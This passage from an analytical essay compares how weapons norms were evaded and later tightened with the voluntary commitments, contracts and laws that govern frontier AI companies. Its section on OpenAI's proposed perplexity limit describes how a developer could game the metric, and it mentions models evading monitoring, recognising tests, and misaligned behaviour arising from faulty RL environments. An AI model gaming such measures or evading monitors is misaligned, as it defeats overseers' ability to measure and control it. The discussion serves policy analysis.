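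A rule can look optional when governments don't address whether an act was legal. In 2022 the United States killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul. President Biden defended the strike without claiming that it was lawful under international law. The Taliban called it a violation, while other governments praised it or kept quiet.

An argument that others neither accept nor firmly reject makes the rule less precise. The United States has defended other drone strikes by claiming a right of self-defence against armed groups on foreign territory, including in countries "unable or unwilling" to deal with them. Some governments agreed with parts of this argument and the dispute is still unresolved, so the next government has a wider range of defensible readings. But most states and international courts clearly rejected the American claim that human rights law does not apply abroad,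 and according to Duroy, that claim left the law as precise as before.

If other governments accept the argument, the rule becomes clearer but more permissive. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that governments were collecting communications data in bulk. Those governments spent the next decade arguing that bulk collection was compatible with the right to privacy, and even human rights courts came to accept this. Duroy adds that a court's endorsement can turn a limit on conduct into a set of procedures, which makes later evasion easier.

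The surveillance case is evidence against an optimistic view of disputes over how a norm applies. Governments argued about how the right to privacy applied to surveillance, and the argument largely ended without their renouncing the right. By the criteria in *International Norm Disputes*, the norm should have stayed robust. It may well have, if robustness means that governments still accept it, but it now gives people less protection.

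Secret legal opinions also let government lawyers develop an interpretation for years without outside challenge. By the time it becomes public, the government has already used it to justify many actions and has little reason to revise it. A contract that lets the Pentagon put AI to "all lawful uses" on classified networks creates the same opportunity. Duroy limits the argument to intelligence work, where governments put national interest first and seldom hold one another to account. Classified military AI is close to that setting, much closer than landmines and cluster munitions, which leave physical evidence on the ground.

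Outside bodies can also tighten a rule. *From norm violations to norm development* (Lesch, 2023) traces how this happened with the ban on torture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the UN Committee against Torture found that Israel and the United States had violated the ban with interrogation methods used against terrorism suspects. In 2008, it responded to its disputes with both governments by issuing a general comment restating that the ban is absolute. The committee called the practices violations, while the courts in the surveillance cases largely accepted the governments' reading. An outside judge can therefore strengthen a norm or lend authority to a narrower version of it. Lesch notes that it has often been hard to reach agreement that a practice is a violation in the cases of targeted killings and autonomous weapons, which leaves the existing rules ambiguous.

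### What Americans would accept in a war

These studies mostly track what governments and institutions say. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tested whether the public dislikes some weapons more than others even when the expected results are the same. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that China and Russia were in conflict with Japan over natural resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships.

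Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people the strike would kill ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Respondents rated each strike from 1 to 5 and then had to choose one from each pair. Because the details varied randomly, the researchers could separate the effect of the weapon from that of the death toll or the odds of success.

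Compared with a conventional strike, using a nuclear weapon lowered approval by 0.91 points, a biological weapon by 0.76, a chemical weapon by 0.73 and cluster munitions by only 0.24. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval by 0.18 points, which is about a fifth of the nuclear penalty and three-quarters of the penalty for cluster munitions. Approval was also 0.57 points lower for a strike that would kill "a massive amount" of people than for one that would kill "some".

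Respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time when it had a 65% chance of success and the nuclear strike had a 95% chance, which made the non-nuclear strike seven times as likely to fail. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the researchers' popular summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes the alternative as conventional, but the figure in the journal article covers every non-nuclear option.

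Respondents placed cluster munitions between ordinary weapons and nuclear or chemical ones, but closer to ordinary weapons. Fewer than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions, while more than two thirds strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Opponents of sending cluster munitions to Ukraine therefore started from a weak position with the American public, and Allison and colleagues think this helps explain why domestic resistance to the transfers failed.

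The results also suggest why the definition route is attractive. If people react strongly to a weapon's category whatever the weapon does, a government gains a lot by getting its weapon out of a stigmatised category. Calling a mine "non-persistent" or a drone a piece of ordnance may improve how people react to it as well as its legal position. The survey told respondents each weapon's category, so it did not test this.

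The survey of hypothetical strikes has other limits. Respondents knew the odds and the rough death toll, whereas people in a real war hear incomplete and partisan accounts. They came from an online panel, so they don't strictly represent Americans, let alone the foreign governments and publics whose reactions sustain an international norm. The United States carried out every imagined strike, so the results don't show how people would react if a partner did it. The survey was also conducted only once, so it can't show whether attitudes to cluster munitions hardened or softened after the transfers began six months later.

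The aversion also may not be moral. Allison and colleagues argue that fear of retaliation is not the main cause, because about 87% of respondents expected China to retaliate after a conventional strike and nearly as many expected it after a chemical one. But they didn't ask how severe the retaliation would be, and a person might reasonably fear retaliation for a nuclear strike more. The survey did not include autonomous weapons or AI targeting. The researchers suggest that such technologies may not yet have faced the public backlash and sustained campaigning that built the aversion to older weapons.

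### Six conditions for survival

The research and the weapons cases suggest several conditions that help a norm survive evasion. Public stigma damages a violator's reputation, and people can react to violations that are visible. Outside monitors can establish what happened when the parties disagree. A norm is also more likely to survive if leaving it is slow or embarrassing, and if people can adapt the rules as fast as the technology changes.

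The number of actors has a less straightforward effect. Supporters of the whaling ban had to win over only a handful of whaling countries, which made it practical for the United States to threaten those countries' seafood exports and access to American fishing grounds. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann credit this pressure with part of the ban's early success. However, fewer than a third of the world's states had endorsed the ban, so it had a narrow base of support when the argument turned against it.

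None of these studies tests all six conditions together, and the weapons entries below come from different norms. The table is a checklist for comparison and can't produce an overall score.

| Condition | Evidence from weapons | Evidence from AI | AI commitments look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stigma | Allison and colleagues found strong aversion to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and mild aversion to cluster munitions | Google's staff revolted over Project Maven in 2018, but the company dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 | Weaker |
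| Visible violations | Inspectors found CS in grenades and soil from the front in Ukraine | Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts | Weaker |
| Outside monitors | OPCW investigators attributed three chemical attacks to Syrian forces in 2020 | OpenAI's own staff would decide whether a rival had weaker safeguards | Weaker |
| Few actors | The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, and Russia and the United States are not among them | Sixteen companies made the original Seoul commitments | Stronger, except where companies publish model weights |
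| Costly exit | Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty takes six months' notice, and a country at war must wait for peace | Anthropic may publish a policy change on the day it takes effect | Weaker |
| Slow change | The missile regime's 1987 thresholds governed American drone exports until 2020 | Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months | Weaker |

AI commitments look weaker on five of the six conditions, but a norm can survive without meeting all of them. The nuclear test moratoria are easy to end but have largely held. Testing carries a strong stigma, and a large test is hard to hide. This suggests that an easy exit is less dangerous when everyone would notice and object. For AI, poor visibility may be a more serious problem than the lack of a withdrawal procedure, because people can't object to a use of Claude on a classified network if they never learn of it.

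The stigma entry is the least certain. A staff revolt at one company is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and the weapons surveys that would allow a fair comparison haven't included AI. Opposition could also grow quickly after a visible disaster, since visible injuries led to the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

### Where AI commitments have an advantage

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government or a group of companies can bring nearly all the important ones together, as the White House did with seven in 2023. But with so few companies, each departure matters more. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty were 3% of its 166 members, while one of five frontier companies would be 20%. A government can also use its leverage over a few companies to weaken restraint, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping two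 restrictions. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the restraint of everyone who downloads them matters too.

AI companies' employees know what their employers are building, and many have objected in public. At Google they helped end the company's work on Maven, and at OpenAI the head of robotics resigned over the Pentagon deal. By contrast, the American officers who helped Iraq plan offensives while knowing it was using gas spoke to reporters only in 2002, some 14 years later. But employees can object only to projects they know about, and their influence can fade, as it did when Google dropped its pledge after less than seven years.

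Companies also publish dated safety frameworks, so anyone can compare two versions and see what changed. That is how critics noticed OpenAI's new competitor clause and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. Members of the missile regime, by contrast, rarely told even each other when they had made an exception. The published frameworks are much less help in finding out whether a company kept a promise while it was in force.

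The kind of promise also matters. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how to apply duties to act than duties to refrain, because people can always argue about how much action is enough. Safety frameworks consist largely of duties to act, such as testing models, protecting weights and assessing risks. They are likely to produce constant argument over what counts as adequate, which can wear a norm down even if nobody attacks it. Restrictions on use are mostly prohibitions, so they should be easier to apply. The bigger dispute over Anthropic's two restrictions was about the company's right to impose them.

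### Quiet compliance leaves few records

All of this evidence has a selection problem. A government that considers using a banned weapon and decides against it rarely announces the decision, but using one may leave victims and photographs and lead to a UN debate. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a norm and 10 do. If researchers learn of 80% of the violations but only 10% of the decisions to hold back, they will find eight violations and nine cases of restraint. The norm will appear to fail 47% of the time instead of 10%.

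Researchers also tend to choose norms that are already in trouble. Zimmermann and colleagues studied contested norms, and Percy and Sandholtz chose norms that others had pronounced dead or dying. Panke and Petersohn's 2016 article was even more selective, examining successful challenges. That sample can help explain why some successful challengers abolish a norm while others only narrow it, but it can't show how often challenges fail. The weapons cases most useful for studying evasion have the same bias, because somebody evaded a norm in nearly all of them.

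The bias can also make norms look stronger than they are. Researchers can't count a secret nuclear test or weapons shipment until someone discovers it. In the example above, if they learned of only 20% of the violations, they would count two violations and nine cases of restraint, an apparent failure rate of 18%. That rate is much closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel out. If every violation stayed hidden, the norm would appear never to fail.

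Both distortions are probably large for AI. A company that delays a model to finish its safety tests may have commercial reasons not to disclose it, and a breach on a classified network may stay secret for years. Companies also have an incentive to publicise restraint that flatters them. Outsiders know about Anthropic's six-week delay because Amodei announced it, but they can't tell how many similar delays other companies have kept quiet.

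The AI record is also very short, and Percy and Sandholtz find norms more resilient over long periods. Someone who judged the ban on chemical weapons only by the years from 1983 to 1988 would have been too pessimistic. The ban looked badly damaged in 1988, but a much stronger treaty was open for signature five years later. The first White House commitments on AI date from 2023, so there has been time to watch companies abandon promises but hardly any to see whether they return to them.

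Researchers can reduce the selection problem by checking every promise on a complete list instead of starting from scandals. The study of companies' White House commitments did this, though its evidence was limited to what the companies had made public.

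## Rules that close each route

Most recorded evasions of weapons norms depended on a gap in a particular rule, and negotiators later closed some of those gaps. They made suppliers responsible for their partners' actions, tightened definitions and set up inspections to check accusations. AI contracts, company policies and new statutes contain rough counterparts to all three measures, though most are newer and weaker.

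### Liability for a partner's conduct

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 16 sets the general rule on partners. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the aiding state had committed it. The articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

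The second condition exempts suppliers that never accepted the underlying ban. Ukraine broke the Mine Ban Treaty when it took American antipersonnel mines, and the United States knew Ukraine was a member. But the United States had never joined, so it could lawfully have acquired the same mines, and Article 16 doesn't make it responsible for Ukraine's breach. The cluster shells are even further outside the rule, because neither country had agreed to give them up.

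Iraq's gas attacks fit the rule better. Iraq was violating the Geneva Protocol, which also bound the United States, and American officials knew about the attacks. However, under the Commission's commentary, the supporter must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, and lawyers disagree about whether near-certain knowledge is enough. The officers who helped Iraq could say that they intended to help it survive, not to facilitate its gas attacks.

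Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica. In the 2007 case, the court did not find Serbia complicit, because the evidence didn't establish that its leaders knew of the plan when they supplied the aid. The court did find that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, for which it was enough that its leaders knew of a serious risk.

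The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, applies a similar standard of risk to exports of conventional weapons. It forbids a transfer if the exporter knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide or certain war crimes. Otherwise the exporter must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". Because the exporter must make this assessment before shipping, it can't easily excuse itself afterwards by saying it never checked.

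The exporting government still judges its own compliance, unless a domestic court intervenes. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court returned the decision to the government but told it to reassess the licence. Many of the largest exporters face even less scrutiny under the treaty. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but said in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify.

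For AI, the nearest equivalent is a contract that binds both the integrator, which builds the model into its software, and the final user. Such a contract can cover more than Article 16 because the supplier only has to show that the customer broke a term, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. But the supplier first has to find out about the breach. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed its customer.

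A better contract would require the integrator to keep logs and report breaches, and would let an auditor with a security clearance read the logs. The auditor could tell Anthropic whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms without revealing any prompts. The auditor would check afterwards, which would also answer the complaint that a supplier wants to be called during an attack. The Pentagon would have to agree to these terms, and it has other suppliers that may not ask for them.

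### The cluster convention's five conditions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions broadly defines a cluster munition as any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. It leaves out smoke, flares and weapons made only for air defence. It also exempts munitions that avoid the two harms the drafters cared about, wide-area effects and duds, but only if they meet all five conditions.

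The table applies these conditions to three weapons. The M483A1 is the older American shell sent to Ukraine. The CBU-105 is an American bomb whose warheads search for vehicles as they fall, and the SMArt 155 is a German shell that works similarly.

| Condition for exemption | M483A1 | CBU-105 | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (88) | No (40) | Yes (2) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No | No | Yes |
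| Each detects and engages a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes |

The CBU-105 shows why the drafters wanted more than one test. The United States judged that the bomb met the 1% limit on duds in American export law and sold it to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch then found unexploded warheads from these bombs in Yemen. Anyone can count the 40 warheads in a CBU-105, but its measured dud rate depends on who does the testing and on what ground.

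China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon also has five parts. China would ban a weapon only if it had all five features, whereas the cluster convention exempts a munition only if it meets all five of the convention's own conditions. Suppose a government has an even chance of winning the argument over any single condition, and the arguments are independent. It would win an exemption from the cluster convention only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), because it must win all five arguments. It would avoid China's ban 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), because it needs to win only one. The experts now drafting an instrument in Geneva could choose either structure.

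Critics of the exemption point out that Germany, France and Sweden made the shells that benefit from it. But the exempted shells carry only two submunitions each, so a manufacturer that designs around the definition has to remove most of the danger. The American army similarly replaced the bomblets in one of its rockets with tungsten fragments, which can't be duds because they don't explode.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and quantity, so a newly invented poison is covered as soon as someone makes it. Inspectors watch chemicals on separate lists most closely, and members can amend those lists without renegotiating the treaty. In 2019 they added the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which Russia had used against Sergei Skripal the year before.

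### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

AI companies' thresholds are closer to the broad half of the chemical definition, because they describe a dangerous ability and let the company decide whether its model has it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something much more exact.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. He is OpenAI's chief scientist and had already called in September for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that are now voluntary, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

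A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as the model's predictions improve. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

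Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

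Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. So far the idea is a proposed definition, and most of the rule has yet to be written.

The definition is already loose because average loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.77, so a rule against going below 0.8 would stop only the second company. Scoring each model per character on the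 same text would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset.

Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. A less extreme version might give those tokens a probability of *e*⁻⁵⁰. If they make up one token in 500, that adds about 0.1 to the average loss, which is a third of the distance between GPT-3.5 and the range that worries Pachocki. The model is still just as good at chemistry. An auditor who read the training code would catch this trick, but probably not every subtler one. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, may not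 be tricks.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and listed three drawbacks of this one.

His main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on practice tasks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

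Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely than pretraining to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

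The objection about reinforcement learning is stronger than the one about cheating, because it holds even if nobody acts in bad faith. OpenAI made o3 more capable through ordinary research that pretraining scores don't measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously. The missile regime's speed test had the same weakness, since it tracked one danger and missed others.

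Pachocki had anticipated much of this. He listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the problems with his own proposal, and he wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because its models would have reached a crude per-token limit sooner than OpenAI's. That interest doesn't make Kaplan wrong, but governments at Geneva also tended to favour wording that suited their own weapons.

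Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If crossing any one of these limits were enough to stop a company, it would have to avoid crossing all of them to continue, just as a munition must meet all five of the cluster convention's conditions to be exempt from the ban. This rule would also stop companies unnecessarily more often. Perplexity is still worth including because the other tests depend on how a model behaves, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

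Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version of the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice flagrant cheating and improve the standard. They worry more about progress that companies discover but don't use. If the limit held for a year while researchers kept finding better training methods, a company that then broke it could catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026) raises the same worry in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and thinks the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as model performance.

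### Agreed evidence about rivals

When governments point to someone else's conduct, the best remedy is usually an inspector whom both sides have agreed to trust. Arms control treaties differ in how easily a member can send one. Once the test ban treaty enters into force, an on-site inspection will need 30 of the 51 votes on its council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it.

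The chemical rule is far stronger on paper, but no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A member that demands one risks being embarrassed by a false accusation or having to reveal how it knew about a real violation. The OPCW has achieved more through its other investigations, which did not require members to formally accuse each other in this way.

AI companies have begun to allow a little outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves", but Open Magazine's *Super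 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the commitments include external audits and that the White House was considering making them binding.

A company can withhold much of the evidence from an outside audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered.

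The redactions are a bigger problem for public debate than they would be for a competitor clause. A rival deciding whether to relax its safeguards needs a yes or no from an evaluator it trusts, not Anthropic's research results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. If OpenAI and Google did the same with some of the same evaluators, each company would have a source inside its rivals without spying.

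A competitor clause would also need a standard of proof. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm "rigorously" what a rival has done, but it doesn't specify how certain the company must be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has dropped its safeguards, then hears a report of a kind that turns up in 80% of cases where safeguards were dropped and 20% of cases where they weren't. The chance rises only to 31%. A second independent report raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. If all three reports came from the same leak, the chance is still 31%.

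A company that promised to wait for three independent reports would rarely act on a false alarm. But if a rival really had defected and each report had an 80% chance of appearing, all three would appear only about half the time (0.8³), so the company would often keep its safeguards while the rival moved ahead. The company could reduce this risk by asking an embedded evaluator instead of waiting for rumours. Russia, China and the United States have no such evaluator for very small nuclear tests.

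### What the laws in force require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they follow it. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

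A large developer that quietly ignores its own framework now breaks the law in California. But the company still writes the framework. Seven weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic deleted its promise to pause, and the law required it only to explain the change. A company can also invoke a competitor clause without breaking the law, as long as the clause is already in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but takes effect only in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

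The European Union's AI Act does more to close the second and third routes. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in that class. The duty still applies if a provider edits its own policy or a rival is careless. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

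The Act leaves room for judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers but must show the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it.

None of these laws does much about partners. The European Act exempts AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also requires model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models, but to catch a customer's misuse, providers would need information from those companies. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, so an Anthropic engineer might speak up, but it doesn't cover an officer using Claude inside Palantir's software, because the officer doesn't work for Anthropic.

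### The proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would go further, though none has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company would no longer have the final say on how to interpret a safety threshold. But approval before release can't control what customers do afterwards, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before seeking approval to release it.

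The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering all three routes. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help to settle accusations about rivals. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would give developers a reason to ask what their customers are doing, though the word "unintended" may exclude cases where a customer deliberately uses a model against someone. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

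Dario Amodei's outline of November 2026 overlaps with these bills. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles, which include compulsory risk assessments and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A number of days is harder to reinterpret than a perplexity score, and the wait gives outsiders time to object, as the notice period in the Mine Ban Treaty does. People would instead argue about what counts as "much stronger".

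### Capture, rigidity and outsiders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new one can. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes laboratories urging governments to restrain their rivals as well as themselves. But California's revenue threshold spares small companies its main duties, and Pachocki gave competitors useful information when he published OpenAI's scores. The exemption for German and French shells suggests that a rule is better judged by what it requires than by the motives of whoever proposed it, since those producers got their exemption only for shells that leave few duds.

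Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as the missile regime's did. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year as methods improve. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need a quarter of that in 2027, which is below California's threshold, and by 2029 it would fall below Europe's too. The European Commission can amend its number without a new law, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend their lists. The Commission could also use this power to loosen the threshold. The chemical lists carry less of this risk because the convention's broad ban applies however the lists are amended.

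Rules also fail to bind anyone who refuses to join or doesn't need the market. The European Act applies to a Chinese or American company that offers its model in Europe, wherever the company trained it. It doesn't cover a laboratory that builds models only for its own army, and it can't recall weights that someone has already downloaded. Larsen and colleagues point out that under pacing rules, outsiders could also steal training methods that companies have discovered but set aside. A limit on the strongest models would therefore need much better security around unused research.
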